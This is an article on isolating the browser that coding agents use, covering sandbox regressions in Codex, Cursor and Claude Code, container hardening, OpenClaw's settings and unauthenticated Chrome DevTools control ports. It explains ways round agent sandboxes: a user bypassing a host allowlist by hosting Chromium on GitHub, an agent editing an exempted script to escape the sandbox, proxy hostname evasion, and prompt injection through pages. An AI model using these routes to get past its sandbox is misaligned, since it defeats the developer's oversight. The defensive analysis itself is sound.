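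The browser also needs access to more hosts than other commands do. The documentation page may load fonts, images and scripts from a dozen servers, and Claude Code normally asks about each unfamiliar host. In auto mode, where a second model reviews the agent's actions, Claude can list the hosts for a single command, but it would have to predict which hosts the page uses or rerun the command each time the proxy refuses one. The developer could allow every domain instead, but that would apply to all sandboxed commands, so the install script could send the SSH keys anywhere. A browser that isn't set up to use the proxy can't connect even to an allowed host.

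Finally, the browser should stay open while the agent edits the style sheet and reloads the page, but a command sandbox normally lasts for one command.

### Failures in Codex, Cursor and Claude Code

The last of these problems appeared in Codex after its developers changed the Linux sandbox. *OpenAI Codex CLI Sandbox Implementation Analysis* (Willison, 2025) describes the older version, which combined a seccomp filter with Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts a process's access to files. On March 11, 2026, the developers made bubblewrap the default. A user then reported two regressions on Linux and on WSL, the Linux environment in Windows. Commands failed to start if the settings listed a writable directory that didn't exist, and background processes left running by a command died when the command ended. One of these processes was a helper that connected Playwright to an open browser.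 Its notification bar appeared, then vanished a few seconds later.

On March 17 the developers fixed the missing directories and left the helper problem to a separate change. They called both problems regressions but didn't explain why the helpers died. *fix(linux-sandbox): always unshare bwrap userns (#13624)* shows the options that Codex passes to bubblewrap, and two of them are probably the cause. `--unshare-pid` gives the command its own process ID (PID) namespace, and `--die-with-parent` kills the sandbox when the process that started it exits. When the first process in a PID namespace dies, the kernel kills all the others, so a browser helper can't survive by detaching from the shell.

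The change also caused trouble on Ubuntu. According to a later entry in *Commit graph* (2026), Codex's bundled copy of bubblewrap failed on some Ubuntu machines where the copy in `/usr/bin` worked. The developers changed Codex to prefer the system's copy.

The cause is less clear in a report from a user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In the forum thread *Playwright failing inside Cursor AI sandbox on Mac w/Tahoe 26.2*, the user had moved to a new Mac with a newer version of macOS. When the agent ran Playwright, the browser started and immediately died, but the same command worked in Cursor's own terminal. A reply suggested that macOS was denying Cursor permission to use the local network, which Playwright supposedly needs for remote debugging. One user answered that the fix worked, but had also deleted two of Cursor's settings files and restarted the computer, and credited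 "some combo" of these steps.

The log in the thread gives some reason to doubt the explanation. Playwright started the browser with `--remote-debugging-pipe`, which sends commands through a pipe and opens no network port. The terminal and the agent are also both part of Cursor, so it isn't obvious why a permission for the whole application would stop only the agent. A conflict between two Seatbelt sandboxes doesn't explain the crash either, because the log shows that Playwright passed `--no-sandbox`. Some other restriction on the agent's commands could be responsible, but nobody in the thread established the cause.

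Ian tried to test VS Code in what he calls Claude Code's sandboxed environment. One failure came when he tried to install Playwright's browser. The download host was blocked, and the request returned a 403 error with the text `host_not_allowed`. Claude Code's proxy also returns a 403 when a command contacts a host that isn't on its list of allowed hosts. Ian doesn't say whether he used the sandbox for shell commands or one of Anthropic's cloud machines, which have their own list.

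He got around the block by uploading a full Chromium build to GitHub, which the environment allowed, and downloading it from there. If a list of allowed hosts includes a site where anyone can publish files, it therefore does little to control which programs enter a sandbox.

The new browser loaded the editor but crashed when Ian took a screenshot. He blamed Chromium's use of several processes, because the crashes stopped when he added `--single-process` and `--no-zygote`. He may be right, but he doesn't identify what made the separate processes fail. The fix also makes the browser much less secure. He had already turned off Chromium's sandbox, and with `--single-process` the page's scripts run in the same process that opens files and makes network connections. This was acceptable for his own test pages, but on the open web a single flaw in the script engine would give an attacker all the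 browser's permissions.

When a browser won't start in the sandbox, the agent or the developer will often run it outside. Claude Code can retry a failed command without the sandbox, normally after asking the developer. The developer can also exempt commands permanently with the `excludedCommands` setting. In both cases the browser gets the full rights of the developer's account, and if Playwright starts it with default settings, Chromium's own sandbox is off too. Exempting a test script in the project directory is even riskier, because the agent can edit the script to run any command outside the sandbox.

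### What a desktop application supplies

Agent developers avoid most of these conflicts by letting a separate program start the browser. A common choice is an MCP server, a program that gives an agent extra tools through the Model Context Protocol. Claude Code runs local MCP servers outside its command sandbox, with the user's full access. A browser started this way can set up its own sandbox, reach the development server and stay open between commands. However, the command sandbox's list of allowed domains doesn't apply to the browser, so the agent may be able to use it to send data to a site that the proxy blocks for the shell.

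The developer can sandbox the helpers again with Anthropic's sandbox runtime, which wraps the whole Claude Code process in Seatbelt or bubblewrap. But the browser then runs inside a command sandbox again, which brings back most of the same conflicts.

The other common choice is a desktop application with a built-in browser. It runs in a logged-in desktop session, so it can open windows and use the display and graphics hardware. Sandboxed commands often lack some of this access. On macOS, for example, Claude Code's sandbox blocks Apple Events, the messages that programs use to control each other, so commands that open a browser window for sign-in fail. The developer can allow Apple Events, but a command could then use them to start any application outside the sandbox without her approval.

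A headless browser can take screenshots without a display, but a desktop session can give it access to graphics hardware, which lets the agent check pages that draw 3D scenes. Ian's working setup couldn't have checked those pages because it disabled both the hardware and its software substitute. The login session also gives the browser access to the system's password store. Playwright avoids that store on a Mac, and the Cursor log shows it passing `--use-mock-keychain`, which substitutes a fake one.

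For the shop task, the most useful difference is that the developer can see the same page as the agent. She can point at the misplaced button, check the result and take over when a site requires a sign-in.

### Codex's browser, from previews to passwords

In May 2026, OpenAI's *In-app browser* described a browser in which Codex could open a local development server or a public page, then click, type, take screenshots and run scripts that inspected the page without changing it. The developer could select an element and attach a comment, such as a request to keep a button's label on one line. Codex asked before it used a new website. The browser didn't support sign-in, cookies, extensions or the user's regular browser profile, so a hostile page that tricked the agent would have given an attacker no accounts to use in that browser.

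For tasks that needed a login, OpenAI offered a separate extension for the user's regular Chrome. OpenAI's *Codex Chrome extension* lists the permissions that Chrome may ask the user to grant, which include access to the page debugger, all data on all websites, and browsing history from all of the user's signed-in devices. Codex limits its own use of these permissions. It asks the user before it interacts with each new website, unless the user has turned those prompts off, and it always asks before it reads the browsing history. Codex's own software enforces these limits, so they don't protect against an attacker who takes over the extension or the application.

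Under this arrangement, the developer could check the shop in a browser with no logins and use Chrome only when a task required an account. By July 2026 the two browsers differed less. OpenAI's *Using the built-in browser in the ChatGPT desktop app* says the built-in browser, now available in Work and Codex chats, supports sign-in, autofill, password management and extensions. It keeps its own state, separate from the user's Chrome profile, until the user clears it.

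The developer's Chrome logins remain separate, but the built-in browser she uses to preview her unfinished shop may now also be logged in to her email. Codex's permission prompt for each new website helps against prompt injection, but not if she has already chosen to always allow the mail site. An attacker who escapes the browser's sandbox could also look for the saved passwords. If she never signs in to anything in the built-in browser, it holds little more than it did in May.

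Supported web pages can also influence ChatGPT more directly, by offering it tools. According to OpenAI's *Using site tools in the ChatGPT desktop app*, ChatGPT discovers these tools automatically. Each tool works only on the page that provides it, and the user can turn the feature off.

A remote browser keeps all of this off the laptop. OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* describes one that at launch worked only on public pages and refused all credentials, though it later gained sign-in. MacStories' *Hands-On with ChatGPT Work's New Cloud Browser Feature* explains that the user logs in on a virtual computer in the cloud, separate from their local cookies and passwords, and that the model can't see what they type into the secure sign-in form. The cloud browser could read the CSS documentation for the shop task, but it can't reach localhost:3000 unless the developer exposes the unfinished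 shop to the internet.

### What a compromised browser can reach

The placements are easiest to compare in the worst case, where a page has taken over the whole browser because it escaped Chromium's sandbox or because that sandbox was off. The first row of the table assumes Claude Code's default settings.

| Where the browser runs | Files within reach | Network within reach | Credentials within reach |
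|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the command sandbox | Reads most of the laptop; writes to the project and a temporary directory | Approved hosts, through the proxy | SSH keys and other readable secrets, and the browser's own logins |
| In a desktop application | Everything the developer's account can read or change, unless the application adds limits | Everything the laptop can reach, including localhost | The same secrets, and any logins saved in the application |
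| In a container beside the agent | The container's files and any mounted directories | Whatever the container's network permits | Logins that someone gave this browser |
| In one container with the agent | The project, the agent program and its settings | Whatever the container's network permits | The browser's logins and any keys the agent uses |

The command sandbox is weaker in practice than it looks in the table. Its main protection is that stolen keys can be sent only to approved hosts, but a browser that reads the open web needs a great many approved hosts. Anthropic also warns that the proxy accepts the hostname a program gives it and doesn't inspect encrypted traffic, so a program may be able to reach other hosts under an approved name. Claude Code has settings that block access to the keys, which is safer than relying on the proxy to stop them from being sent out. Even with the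 keys blocked, the attacker could still edit the shop's source code.

Of the three options, a desktop application exposes the most, but its browser can usually keep Chromium's own sandbox on, which an attacker must escape first. The application may also hold powerful permissions for other features, and an attacker who gains control of it may be able to use them. For example, OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* says that the plugin ChatGPT uses to control other Mac applications needs permission to record the screen and use the accessibility controls.

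Running the browser in a separate container beside the agent, as OpenClaw does, exposes the least. This takes more work to set up, because the browser needs a route to the development server and the agent needs a route to the browser's control port. The agent also can't start the container from inside Claude Code's sandbox, because Docker commands don't work there. Exempting all Docker commands from the sandbox would give the agent control of the laptop, so it is safer for the developer or a trusted launcher to start the container before the task begins.

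Running the agent and the browser in one container protects the laptop much better, but not the project. An attacker who controls the browser can read and change the source code, and possibly alter the agent's settings so that it behaves differently in the next session.

The developer might want to separate the two by running the command sandbox inside the container. On Linux, bubblewrap often can't do this fully because it can't mount a fresh `/proc`, the directory where the kernel lists running processes, in an unprivileged container. Claude Code's `enableWeakerNestedSandbox` setting gives sandboxed commands the container's existing `/proc` instead. Those commands can then see information about other processes, which may include the command line that started the browser and the control port number it contains. Anthropic says the setting considerably weakens security and recommends it only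 if the outer container already provides the isolation the developer needs. With or without this setting, the command sandbox covers only shell commands, so it wouldn't confine a browser started by an MCP server.

iximiuz Labs' *Coding Agent with Browser Access* reverses the arrangement by putting the agent in a disposable virtual machine and leaving the browser on the laptop. The developer starts a second Chrome with an empty profile in a temporary directory and its control port set to 9222. She forwards that port into the virtual machine, where the agent uses it to control Chrome through an MCP server. She also forwards the development server's port to the laptop so that Chrome can open the shop.

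This keeps the agent's shell and its packages away from the laptop's files, and the developer can watch the page in an ordinary window. Chrome runs directly on the desktop, so its own sandbox works without changes to Docker. However, a page that escapes that sandbox gets all the rights on the laptop listed in the table's second row.

The forwarded port gives programs in the virtual machine a second route to the laptop. One of them, such as the layout package, could use it to direct Chrome to other services on the laptop's localhost. Chrome can also open local files as pages, so although an empty profile protects the developer's logins, the program may still be able to read her files through the browser.

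### Isolating the tool or isolating the agent

Companies that run agents on their servers face the same choice on a larger scale. *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) describes how Browser Use, a company that runs millions of web agents, first isolated only the dangerous tool, code execution. The agent program ran on the company's main servers and sent each piece of code to a separate sandbox, which held no secrets. The company later moved the entire agent into a sandbox.

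The company changed the design mostly for operational reasons; Cundric writes that security was fine under the first one. The agents had shared a process with the company's public API, so every software update killed all the running agents, and an agent that used too much memory slowed the service for everyone. Each agent now has its own microVM, which starts in under a second, and the company can restart one agent or add a hundred without affecting the rest.

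Moving the agent created a security problem, because an agent normally needs keys for the model provider and file storage. Browser Use keeps those keys in a separate service called the control plane. The sandbox receives only a session token, a session number and the control plane's address. To call the model, it sends the new messages to the control plane, which adds the earlier conversation and the real key. To save a file, the sandbox requests a temporary upload address that works only for that session. The sandbox's private network lets it connect only to the control plane, so a stolen token is useless elsewhere. An attacker inside the sandbox could probably still use the token to make model calls or request that session's files until the session ends.

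Cundric's goal is an agent with "nothing worth stealing and nothing worth preserving." He says the design adds a network hop to every operation and requires three services instead of one, but that the delay is negligible compared with the model's response time.

A coding agent's sandbox has to contain the source code, which may be the most valuable thing the company owns, and the agent's edits, such as a corrected style sheet, have to survive the task. If the browser runs in the same sandbox, a hostile documentation page needs only to compromise the browser to steal the code or plant a change in it. Attacking the browser from inside the sandbox is even easier, because a package's install script can read the browser's cookies from disk without exploiting any flaw if it runs under the same user account.

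Browser Use's control plane would protect the model provider's key from such an attack, but not the files that the agent has to read. Running the browser under a separate user account inside the sandbox would stop the install script from opening the browser's profile and the browser from editing the project. But a flaw in the kernel they share could remove that boundary.

The developer can also combine the two designs by running the whole agent, with its shell, development server and source code, in one container and the browser in another. An attacker in the browser's container gets the shop's pages and any logins the task needed, while an attacker in the agent's container gets the code. The development server's port and the control port still connect the two containers, and the control port needs stricter protection.

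## Building a disposable browser container

The agent, its shell and the development server run in one container, and the developer needs a second container for the browser alone. She can start it with a single `docker run` command. Most of the options below replace Docker defaults that suit a small web server better than a browser, which runs untrusted scripts, starts dozens of threads and can use gigabytes of memory.

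### The image

The image should already contain the browser. According to a comment in the Dockerfile from OpenClaw's *feat(docker): add opt-in sandbox support for Docker deployments*, putting Chromium in the image adds about 300 MB but avoids a Playwright installation of 60 to 90 seconds at every container start. Installing the browser at startup also removes several protections, because a container that installs packages needs network access, a writable root filesystem and the root user, according to OpenClaw's sandboxing guide.

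The developer should also pin the image to an exact version. A tag such as `latest` can later refer to a different image, so a screenshot may change because of a new font even if the agent changed nothing on the page. A digest, which is a hash of the image's contents, always refers to the same image. Playwright's images also need pinning because each contains the browsers for one Playwright release. Browserless' *Three ways you can run Playwright in Docker* warns that a version mismatch appears only at runtime, as a "browser executable not found" error.

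Pinning also preserves the browser's flaws. An image built before Chrome's developers fixed the WebGPU flaw CVE-2026-4678 still has it, no matter how often the developer recreates the container. Puppeteer Guide recommends choosing the browser version in one's own Dockerfile, instead of inheriting it from a base image, and updating it constantly. The chromedp project, which makes a Go library for controlling browsers, publishes headless-shell images daily from Chrome's stable, beta and dev channels. The developer can therefore update her pinned version every week or so and compare the shop's screenshots before and after.

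### The command

This command starts a container from chromedp's image. `VERSION` and `DIGEST` stand for the pinned values, and `shop-net` is a Docker network the developer created for the two containers. `chromium.json` is Docker's full seccomp profile plus Playwright's extra rule.

```
docker run --detach --rm --init --name shop-browser \
  --user nobody --env HOME=/tmp \
  --cap-drop=ALL --cap-add=SYS_CHROOT \
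  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --security-opt seccomp=chromium.json \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,nodev,size=512m \
  --shm-size=1g \
  --memory=3g --memory-swap=3g --cpus=2 --pids-limit=512 \
  --network=shop-net \
  --entrypoint /headless-shell/headless-shell \
  docker.io/chromedp/headless-shell:VERSION@sha256:DIGEST \
  --user-data-dir=/tmp/profile --disable-gpu \
  --remote-debugging-address=0.0.0.0 --remote-debugging-port=9222
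```

Options before the image name are for Docker, and those after it are for the browser. The sizes are starting points for a few open pages, not measured minimums.

`--user` and the seccomp profile are essential for security because Chromium's own sandbox needs both. `--shm-size` prevents the most common crash, and `--memory` stops the container from using up the laptop's memory. The command also mounts no host directory, publishes no port and doesn't use `--privileged`, which is just as important. The browser would start without the remaining restrictions, but they limit what an attacker can do.

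`--cap-drop=ALL` removes the capabilities that Docker grants by default. The user `nobody` doesn't hold them anyway, but a setuid program in the image might gain them, though `no-new-privileges` also prevents that. The developer has to add back `CAP_SYS_CHROOT` because Chromium's sandbox calls `chroot`, which Docker's seccomp profile allows only in containers with that capability. Adding it loosens the profile without giving `nobody` any power over the container itself. Without it, Chromium's sandbox fails even if user namespaces work.

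`--read-only` stops every process from writing to the container's root filesystem. The `nobody` user already can't change most of those files, so the option does more to keep the container disposable than to protect it from attack. The browser can write only to `/tmp` and `/dev/shm`, which the kernel keeps in memory and discards when the container stops. The profile, cookies and cache are all in `/tmp/profile`. Setting `--memory-swap` to the same value as `--memory` prevents the container from using swap, so the kernel can't write those cookies to the laptop's disk.

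`--init` starts a small program as the container's first process. According to Docker, this program forwards signals and reaps processes. When a Linux process ends, it keeps its process ID until its parent reaps it by collecting its exit status. If the parent has already exited, the container's first process has to do this, and a browser running as the first process may not. The dead processes, known as zombies, then accumulate and count toward the process limit until Chromium can't start another renderer. This takes a while, so `--init` matters much more in a container that runs for a week than in one that runs for five minutes.

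`--pids-limit` keeps code that endlessly starts processes from filling the host's process table. The limit also counts threads, and Chromium uses many, so a value that suits a web server can stop the browser from opening a page. `--cpus=2` keeps a script with an endless loop from slowing down the whole laptop. When the container reaches its memory limit, the kernel kills a process inside it, usually a renderer, because Chromium marks renderers to be killed first. The agent then sees a crashed page and can reopen it. If the development server runs in the same container, a heavy page could starve it too, which Browserless lists as one reason for a separate browser container.

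The shared network lets the agent reach port 9222 in the browser's container. Any other container on `shop-net` could control the browser too, so no others should join. The development server has to listen on its container's network address because the browser can't reach the other container's localhost. If the server runs directly on the laptop, the developer can add `--add-host=hostmachine:host-gateway`, as suggested in Playwright's documentation, and have the browser open `hostmachine:3000`. On Linux, this name points to the laptop's address on Docker's network, not to the host's localhost as the documentation states, so the browser can't reach a server that listens only on localhost.

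### Shared memory

Chromium's processes pass large pieces of data, such as images of parts of a page, through shared memory. On Linux, they create this memory as files in `/dev/shm`. Docker gives each container its own `/dev/shm` of 64 MB.

An uncompressed screenshot takes four bytes per pixel. A screenshot of the shop at phone size, 412 by 892 pixels, takes about 1.5 MB, or 13 MB on a phone screen with three times as many pixels in each direction. A full-page screenshot of a documentation page 1,280 pixels wide and 16,000 high takes 82 MB. Chromium draws pages in pieces, so these figures don't predict exactly when it will fail, but they show how a browser can pass every test on simple pages and crash on a long one.

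Running out of space in `/dev/shm` can crash the browser with an error that looks unrelated to memory. A program can create a file there that is larger than the remaining space, and the kernel may not detect the shortage until the program writes to the file. An ordinary memory write can't return an error, so the kernel sends the process a signal that normally kills it. chromedp says this can appear as a `BUS_ADRERR` error and recommends `--shm-size 2G`.

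`--shm-size` is the best of the three common fixes because it raises the limit without reserving memory, and the container keeps its own `/dev/shm`. Files there still count toward `--memory`, as do files in `/tmp`. In the command above, the two directories can hold a total of 1.5 GB, which would leave 1.5 GB for the browser's other memory. With `--shm-size=2g` and a 2 GB memory limit, the browser may still crash because the container can reach its memory limit before `/dev/shm` is full.

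The Chromium flag `--disable-dev-shm-usage` puts these files in `/tmp`. In a default container `/tmp` is on disk, and Browserless advises against the flag because it "trades crashes for slower page loads". The flag still helps on hosting services that don't let the customer set `--shm-size`. It would not help in the container above, because `/tmp` there is also in memory and has a lower limit.

`--ipc=host` makes the container share the host's `/dev/shm`, as well as the message queues and semaphores that the host's programs use to coordinate. The host's `/dev/shm` is usually much larger than the container's, so the crashes stop. However, the browser can now see other programs' shared memory on the laptop, and only file permissions protect it. Linux identifies users by number, and unless Docker remaps the numbers, user 1000 in the container is also user 1000 on the host, which is often the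 developer's own account. An attacker who controls a browser running as that user could read or change the shared memory of the developer's desktop programs. Files that the browser leaves in the host's `/dev/shm` also remain after the container is removed.

Playwright nevertheless recommends `--ipc=host` for Chromium and includes it in both of its example commands, one of which is meant for untrusted websites. The other runs the browser as root, whose default capabilities override most file permissions. The option does less harm under Docker Desktop, where "host" means the virtual machine running Docker, not the laptop. But a browser that reads the open web doesn't need `--ipc=host`, because `--shm-size` fixes the same crash without sharing the host's IPC namespace.

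### From start to deletion

A trusted launcher, such as a short script that the developer runs before the agent starts, can manage the container in five steps:

1. It runs the command and starts copying the container's log to a file on the laptop.
2. It requests `/json/version` from the control port until the browser answers, and gives up after a fixed time.
3. It hands the browser to the agent, which opens the shop, measures the button and takes screenshots.
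4. It copies out any files that the task needs.
5. It runs `docker stop`, and `--rm` deletes the container.

The second step is necessary because Docker reports a container as running as soon as its first process starts, before the browser accepts commands. An agent that connects too early is refused and may conclude the browser is broken. OpenClaw waits up to 12 seconds by default.

Screenshots need no export step because the browser sends the image over the control connection and the agent program saves it on its own side. Downloaded files are harder to export because `docker cp`, the usual command for copying files out of a container, can't read directories that exist only in memory. The launcher can instead run `docker exec shop-browser cat` with the file's path and redirect the output to a file.

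The launcher has to copy the log from the start, because `--rm` deletes Docker's copy as soon as the browser exits. Otherwise, a browser that crashes after two seconds would leave no log to examine. While debugging, the developer can omit `--rm` to keep the log, then delete the container by hand. The contents of `/tmp` still disappear when the container stops.

The last step, removing the container, often goes wrong because `--rm` acts only when the browser exits, and a crashed agent can't close its browser. Browserless notes that a browser left open by a crashed script keeps running and holding memory. The launcher therefore needs its own deadline and should stop the container however the task ends. Browserless' container closes sessions after 30 seconds by default, which is too short for an agent that edits a style sheet between checks of the page.

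### One container per task, session or agent

The launcher can create a browser container for each task, each session (one conversation with the agent, which may include several tasks), or each agent. Creating fewer containers reduces waiting but leaves more state from earlier work.

| A new container for each | Waiting | Memory | Cookies and cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | One browser start per task | Freed after each task, but parallel tasks each need a browser | Gone after the task |
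| Session | One browser start per session | Held while the developer is away | Shared by all tasks in the session |
| Agent | One browser start, then none until someone replaces the container | Held for days, but with only one browser | Shared by all of the agent's sessions |

Published measurements are scarce, but the few available suggest that preparing the image in advance matters more than the scope of each container. If every container installs its own browser, which takes 60 to 90 seconds in OpenClaw, creating a new container for each small task is impractical. With a prepared image, the wait is mainly for the browser to start. OpenClaw allows up to 12 seconds for this, which suggests that its developers expect it to take less. Browser Use's microVMs start in under a second, so even a separate kernel need not add much to the wait.

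*AgentBay* (Piao, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes an Alibaba Cloud service that also discards whole environments. It gives each session its own virtual machine and destroys the machine and all its data when the session ends. The paper gives no start times or memory figures. Its list of contributions describes the evaluation as using "hypothetical data", so the results are weak evidence about cost or security. The developer can measure memory use by running `docker stats` while the agent works on her own shop.

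Leftover state can spoil the task even without an attacker. If the browser cached the old style sheet, the agent may fix the button, see no change and change it again. Cookies cause more confusing errors, because browsers don't separate them by port. If the container's browser was used yesterday for another project under the same host name, it will send that project's login cookie to the shop.

A browser context separates tasks with less overhead. It works like a private window, with its own cookies and cache inside a running browser, and a new one opens almost at once. The agent program has to create one explicitly. Browserless' sample code uses the first context that already exists, which in a browser that stays open between tasks would still contain everything the previous task left there. Contexts also don't protect against an attacker who takes over the browser process, since that process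 manages them all.

For the shop task, using one container for the session and a new browser context each time the agent checks the page is a reasonable middle ground. Reading a third-party documentation site justifies a separate container because that step is the most likely to compromise the browser. Starting one from a prepared image should take a few seconds.

### What outlives the container

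Anything the developer mounts into the container remains after the container is deleted, including any changes made to it. For example, the `sbx run` command in Docker's own product for running coding agents mounts the current directory unless the user names another path. Docker's *Default security posture* page says the agent can then change anything in that directory, including hidden files, build scripts and Git hooks, and an older copy of the page adds that changes appear on the host immediately. A Git hook is a script that Git runs at certain moments, such as before each commit. If a compromised browser can write one into the shop's project directory, the attacker's code runs on the laptop at the developer's next commit, outside every container and perhaps days after the launcher deleted the browser.

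When people mount the project directory into a browser container, it is usually to collect screenshots, but the control connection already delivers those. If a tool must write files, the developer can mount a separate, empty directory. Mounting the project directory read-only prevents changes, but the browser can still read its files, including any settings file that contains the database password.

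A saved profile has the same effect. According to Docker, `--rm` also removes a container's anonymous volumes (storage areas created without a name) but keeps named ones. If a command contains `-v browser-profile:/profile`, every new container starts with the old logins, cache and anything a hostile page stored, even though the command looks as disposable as the one above. If someone signs in and then builds an image from the result, every container made from that image also starts with those logins.

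Files downloaded in the container are later opened outside it, by programs that lack its restrictions. An HTML or SVG file from a hostile site can run scripts in the developer's everyday browser, and an archive may contain a package whose install script runs in the developer's shell. The launcher can reduce this risk by copying out only the files the task asked for, and only if they are of the expected type. A screenshot that is safe to open can still contain a prompt injection that reaches the model.

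Docker keeps some data itself. OpenClaw warns that anyone who can run `docker inspect` can see a password that the launcher passes to the container as an environment variable. A log on the laptop may also contain web addresses with login tokens.

### OpenClaw's browser container

OpenClaw's published code and documentation show how one agent combines these settings. Its main program, the Gateway, runs on the host and starts the containers through Docker. Sandboxing and the sandboxed browser are both off by default. The configuration reference also lists the browser among the tools that a sandboxed session may not use, so a user has to change several settings before the browser container runs.

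By default, OpenClaw's containers for shell commands have no network, a read-only root filesystem and no capabilities. The browser can't work without a network, so its container joins one called `openclaw-sandbox-browser` instead of Docker's default network. If the shop's database runs on the default network, a compromised browser can't reach it directly over that network. OpenClaw also blocks containers from using the host's network, and it blocks them from sharing another container's network namespace unless the user overrides that restriction.

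OpenClaw refuses to mount system directories such as `/etc` and `/proc`, Docker's control socket, and common locations for credentials, including `~/.ssh` and `~/.aws`. It follows symbolic links before checking a path, so it also rejects links inside the project that lead to a forbidden directory.

By default, the browser's container gets the same extra mounts as the container for shell commands. A developer who mounts the shop's source code so that the agent can edit it may therefore give the browser write access too. According to OpenClaw, setting an explicit empty list, `browser.binds: []`, replaces the inherited mounts.

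OpenClaw creates one container per agent by default, but the user can choose one per session or one that all sandboxed sessions share. By default, it removes containers that have been idle for 24 hours or are seven days old. A container in regular use could therefore keep the same cookies for about a week, so `scope: "session"` suits the shop task better.

The image starts Chromium with about twenty flags. Most save resources or switch off features that a container can't support. `--disable-dev-shm-usage` avoids the 64 MB shared memory limit without changing Docker's settings. `--renderer-process-limit=2` saves memory, although Chromium may exceed the limit to keep different sites in separate renderers. Three flags turn off 3D graphics, so an agent can't check a page that draws a 3D scene until the user sets `OPENCLAW_BROWSER_DISABLE_GRAPHICS_FLAGS=0`. Two more disable crash reports, which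 leaves less to examine if a hostile page crashes the browser.

*Security* (Koc, 2026), a patch of February 21, removed the `--no-sandbox` flag from OpenClaw's entrypoint, the script that starts Chromium in the container. Since then, the script has added the flag only if `OPENCLAW_BROWSER_NO_SANDBOX` is 1, and the default is 0. A week after the patch, another OpenClaw change made the program that creates the containers set this variable to 1 every time, and marked existing containers as outdated so that they would pick up the new value. Chromium's sandbox was therefore on by default for someone who started the image by hand, but off for OpenClaw's own users.

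A comment in the second change gives two reasons: Chromium's sandbox "cannot work inside Docker containers" because Docker doesn't grant the necessary privileges by default, and "the container itself provides isolation, so --no-sandbox is safe here." The first reason is right about Docker's defaults, but a project can change them, as Playwright's seccomp profile shows. The second conflicts with OpenClaw's own security advisory, published days later, which treats the flag as a flaw.

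Vulnerability scanners may not detect this. GitLab rates the original problem 5.3 out of 10 and lists version 2026.2.21 as fixed, so a scanner that compares only version numbers will report any later release as safe, even one that sets the variable.

Later documentation suggests that the sandbox stayed off. The guide shipped with OpenClaw 2026.6.9 says the image adds `--no-sandbox` only when the `noSandbox` setting is on, but the guide also lists `--no-zygote` among the flags that Chromium always receives. Chromium's sandbox depends on the zygote, so Chromium exits with an error if it gets `--no-zygote` without `--no-sandbox`. If the list is accurate, Chromium won't start when `noSandbox` is off.

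OpenClaw lets users supply their own browser image with its own entrypoint. To restore Chromium's sandbox, that entrypoint must leave out both flags and ignore the variable, and the container also needs the seccomp profile. Without these changes, a compromised renderer can read the logins from all the agent's sessions, which share one browser profile by default.

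## The control port: who can drive the browser

In the two-container setup, the agent controls the browser through port 9222, and any other program that connects to that port gets the same control. The port accepts commands in the Chrome DevTools Protocol (CDP), which Chrome's built-in debugging tools and most Chromium automation libraries, including Playwright, use.

### One screenshot, message by message

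A client (any program that connects) first requests a list of open pages over HTTP. According to Chrome DevTools, the list includes a WebSocket address for each page. A WebSocket is a connection that stays open so both sides can send messages at any time. Datacadamia's *Chrome DevTool protocol (CDP)* explains that each command is a JSON message with an `id`, a `method` and sometimes `params`, and that the reply repeats the `id`.

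In this example, Chrome runs directly on the laptop and the client takes a picture of the shop:

```
GET http://localhost:9222/json/list
[{"type": "page", "url": "about:blank",
  "webSocketDebuggerUrl": "ws://localhost:9222/devtools/page/7A41..."}]

sent      {"id": 1, "method": "Page.enable"}
received  {"id": 1, "result": {}}
sent      {"id": 2, "method": "Page.navigate",
           "params": {"url": "http://localhost:3000"}}
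received  {"id": 2, "result": {"frameId": "7A41...", "loaderId": "C09E..."}}
received  {"method": "Page.loadEventFired", "params": {"timestamp": 5121.7}}
sent      {"id": 3, "method": "Page.captureScreenshot"}
received  {"id": 3, "result": {"data": "iVBORw0KGgo..."}}
```

The message without an `id` is an event, which the browser sends when the page has loaded. The last reply contains the screenshot as text, and the agent program converts it back into an image. If the browser ran in its own container, the client would replace localhost:3000 with the address of the development server's container.

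A program that starts the browser can use `--remote-debugging-pipe` instead of a port, as Playwright did in the Cursor log. The same messages then travel through two pipes, one for commands and one for replies, so other programs have no port to connect to.

### What a client can do

The connection that took the screenshot also allows much more:

- **Read cookies.** `Storage.getCookies` returns the browser's cookies, including those that websites hide from scripts. An attacker can often use a login cookie from another computer.
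- **Run scripts in any page.** `Runtime.evaluate` runs code with the page's own access, so on the shop's administration page it could change prices.
- **Open local files.** `Page.navigate` accepts `file://` addresses unless a browser policy blocks them. The browser process opens the file, so Chromium's sandbox doesn't prevent this. On the laptop the file could be an SSH key, but in a container it can only be a file that the container holds.
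- **Move files.** `DOM.setFileInputFiles` attaches a local file to a page's upload form, and `Browser.setDownloadBehavior` chooses where downloads go.

Chrome has accepted several clients at once since version 63, so an intruder can do all this without disconnecting the agent.

CDP has no authentication. The browser gives its WebSocket address to anyone who requests `/json/list`, so the long random identifier in the address doesn't work as a password. Chrome for Developers' *Chrome DevTools Protocol* shows that the reply to `/json/version` includes a similar address for controlling the whole browser. Anyone who can reach the port can therefore use it, though Chrome tries to block web pages by checking two request headers.

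### Following the port out of the container

If Chromium listens only on 127.0.0.1, the container's loopback address, only programs in the browser's container can connect to the control port. A renderer running with `--no-sandbox` can therefore still connect, but the agent can't because it runs in a separate container.

The developer has to open the port on the container's Docker network address so the agent can connect. The command in the previous section does this with `--remote-debugging-address=0.0.0.0`, which makes the browser listen on all of the container's addresses. The option works in the headless shell, but full Chrome generally ignores it, so many images add a small program that forwards connections from the container's network address to 127.0.0.1. Once the port is open, every container on the same network can connect. On Linux, every program on the laptop can too, because the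 laptop has its own address on that network.

Publishing a port makes Docker forward connections from the laptop to the container. With `-p 127.0.0.1:9222:9222`, Docker accepts them only on the laptop's loopback address, so any program on the laptop can connect but other machines can't. In Docker Desktop, containers can also reach services on the laptop's localhost through the name `host.docker.internal`, so a container on an unrelated network may be able to connect too. A Japanese guide, *Docker版n8nでホストPCのPlaywright MCPを使用する* (2025), uses this name to connect n8n, a workflow tool in a container, to a Playwright server on the host.

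The shorter form `-p 9222:9222`, which chromedp uses in its examples, publishes the port on every network interface by default. Anyone on the same office or café network may be able to control the browser. A firewall on the laptop may not help, because on Linux Docker adds its own rules, which can bypass a simple firewall such as ufw.

Publishing the port on every interface also weakens the separation between Docker networks. Playbooks' *Playwright Browser Automation MCP server* tells users whose container isn't on the server's network to connect through the host, at 172.17.0.1 on Linux. A compromised container could reach the shop's browser the same way, even though the developer never added it to `shop-net`.

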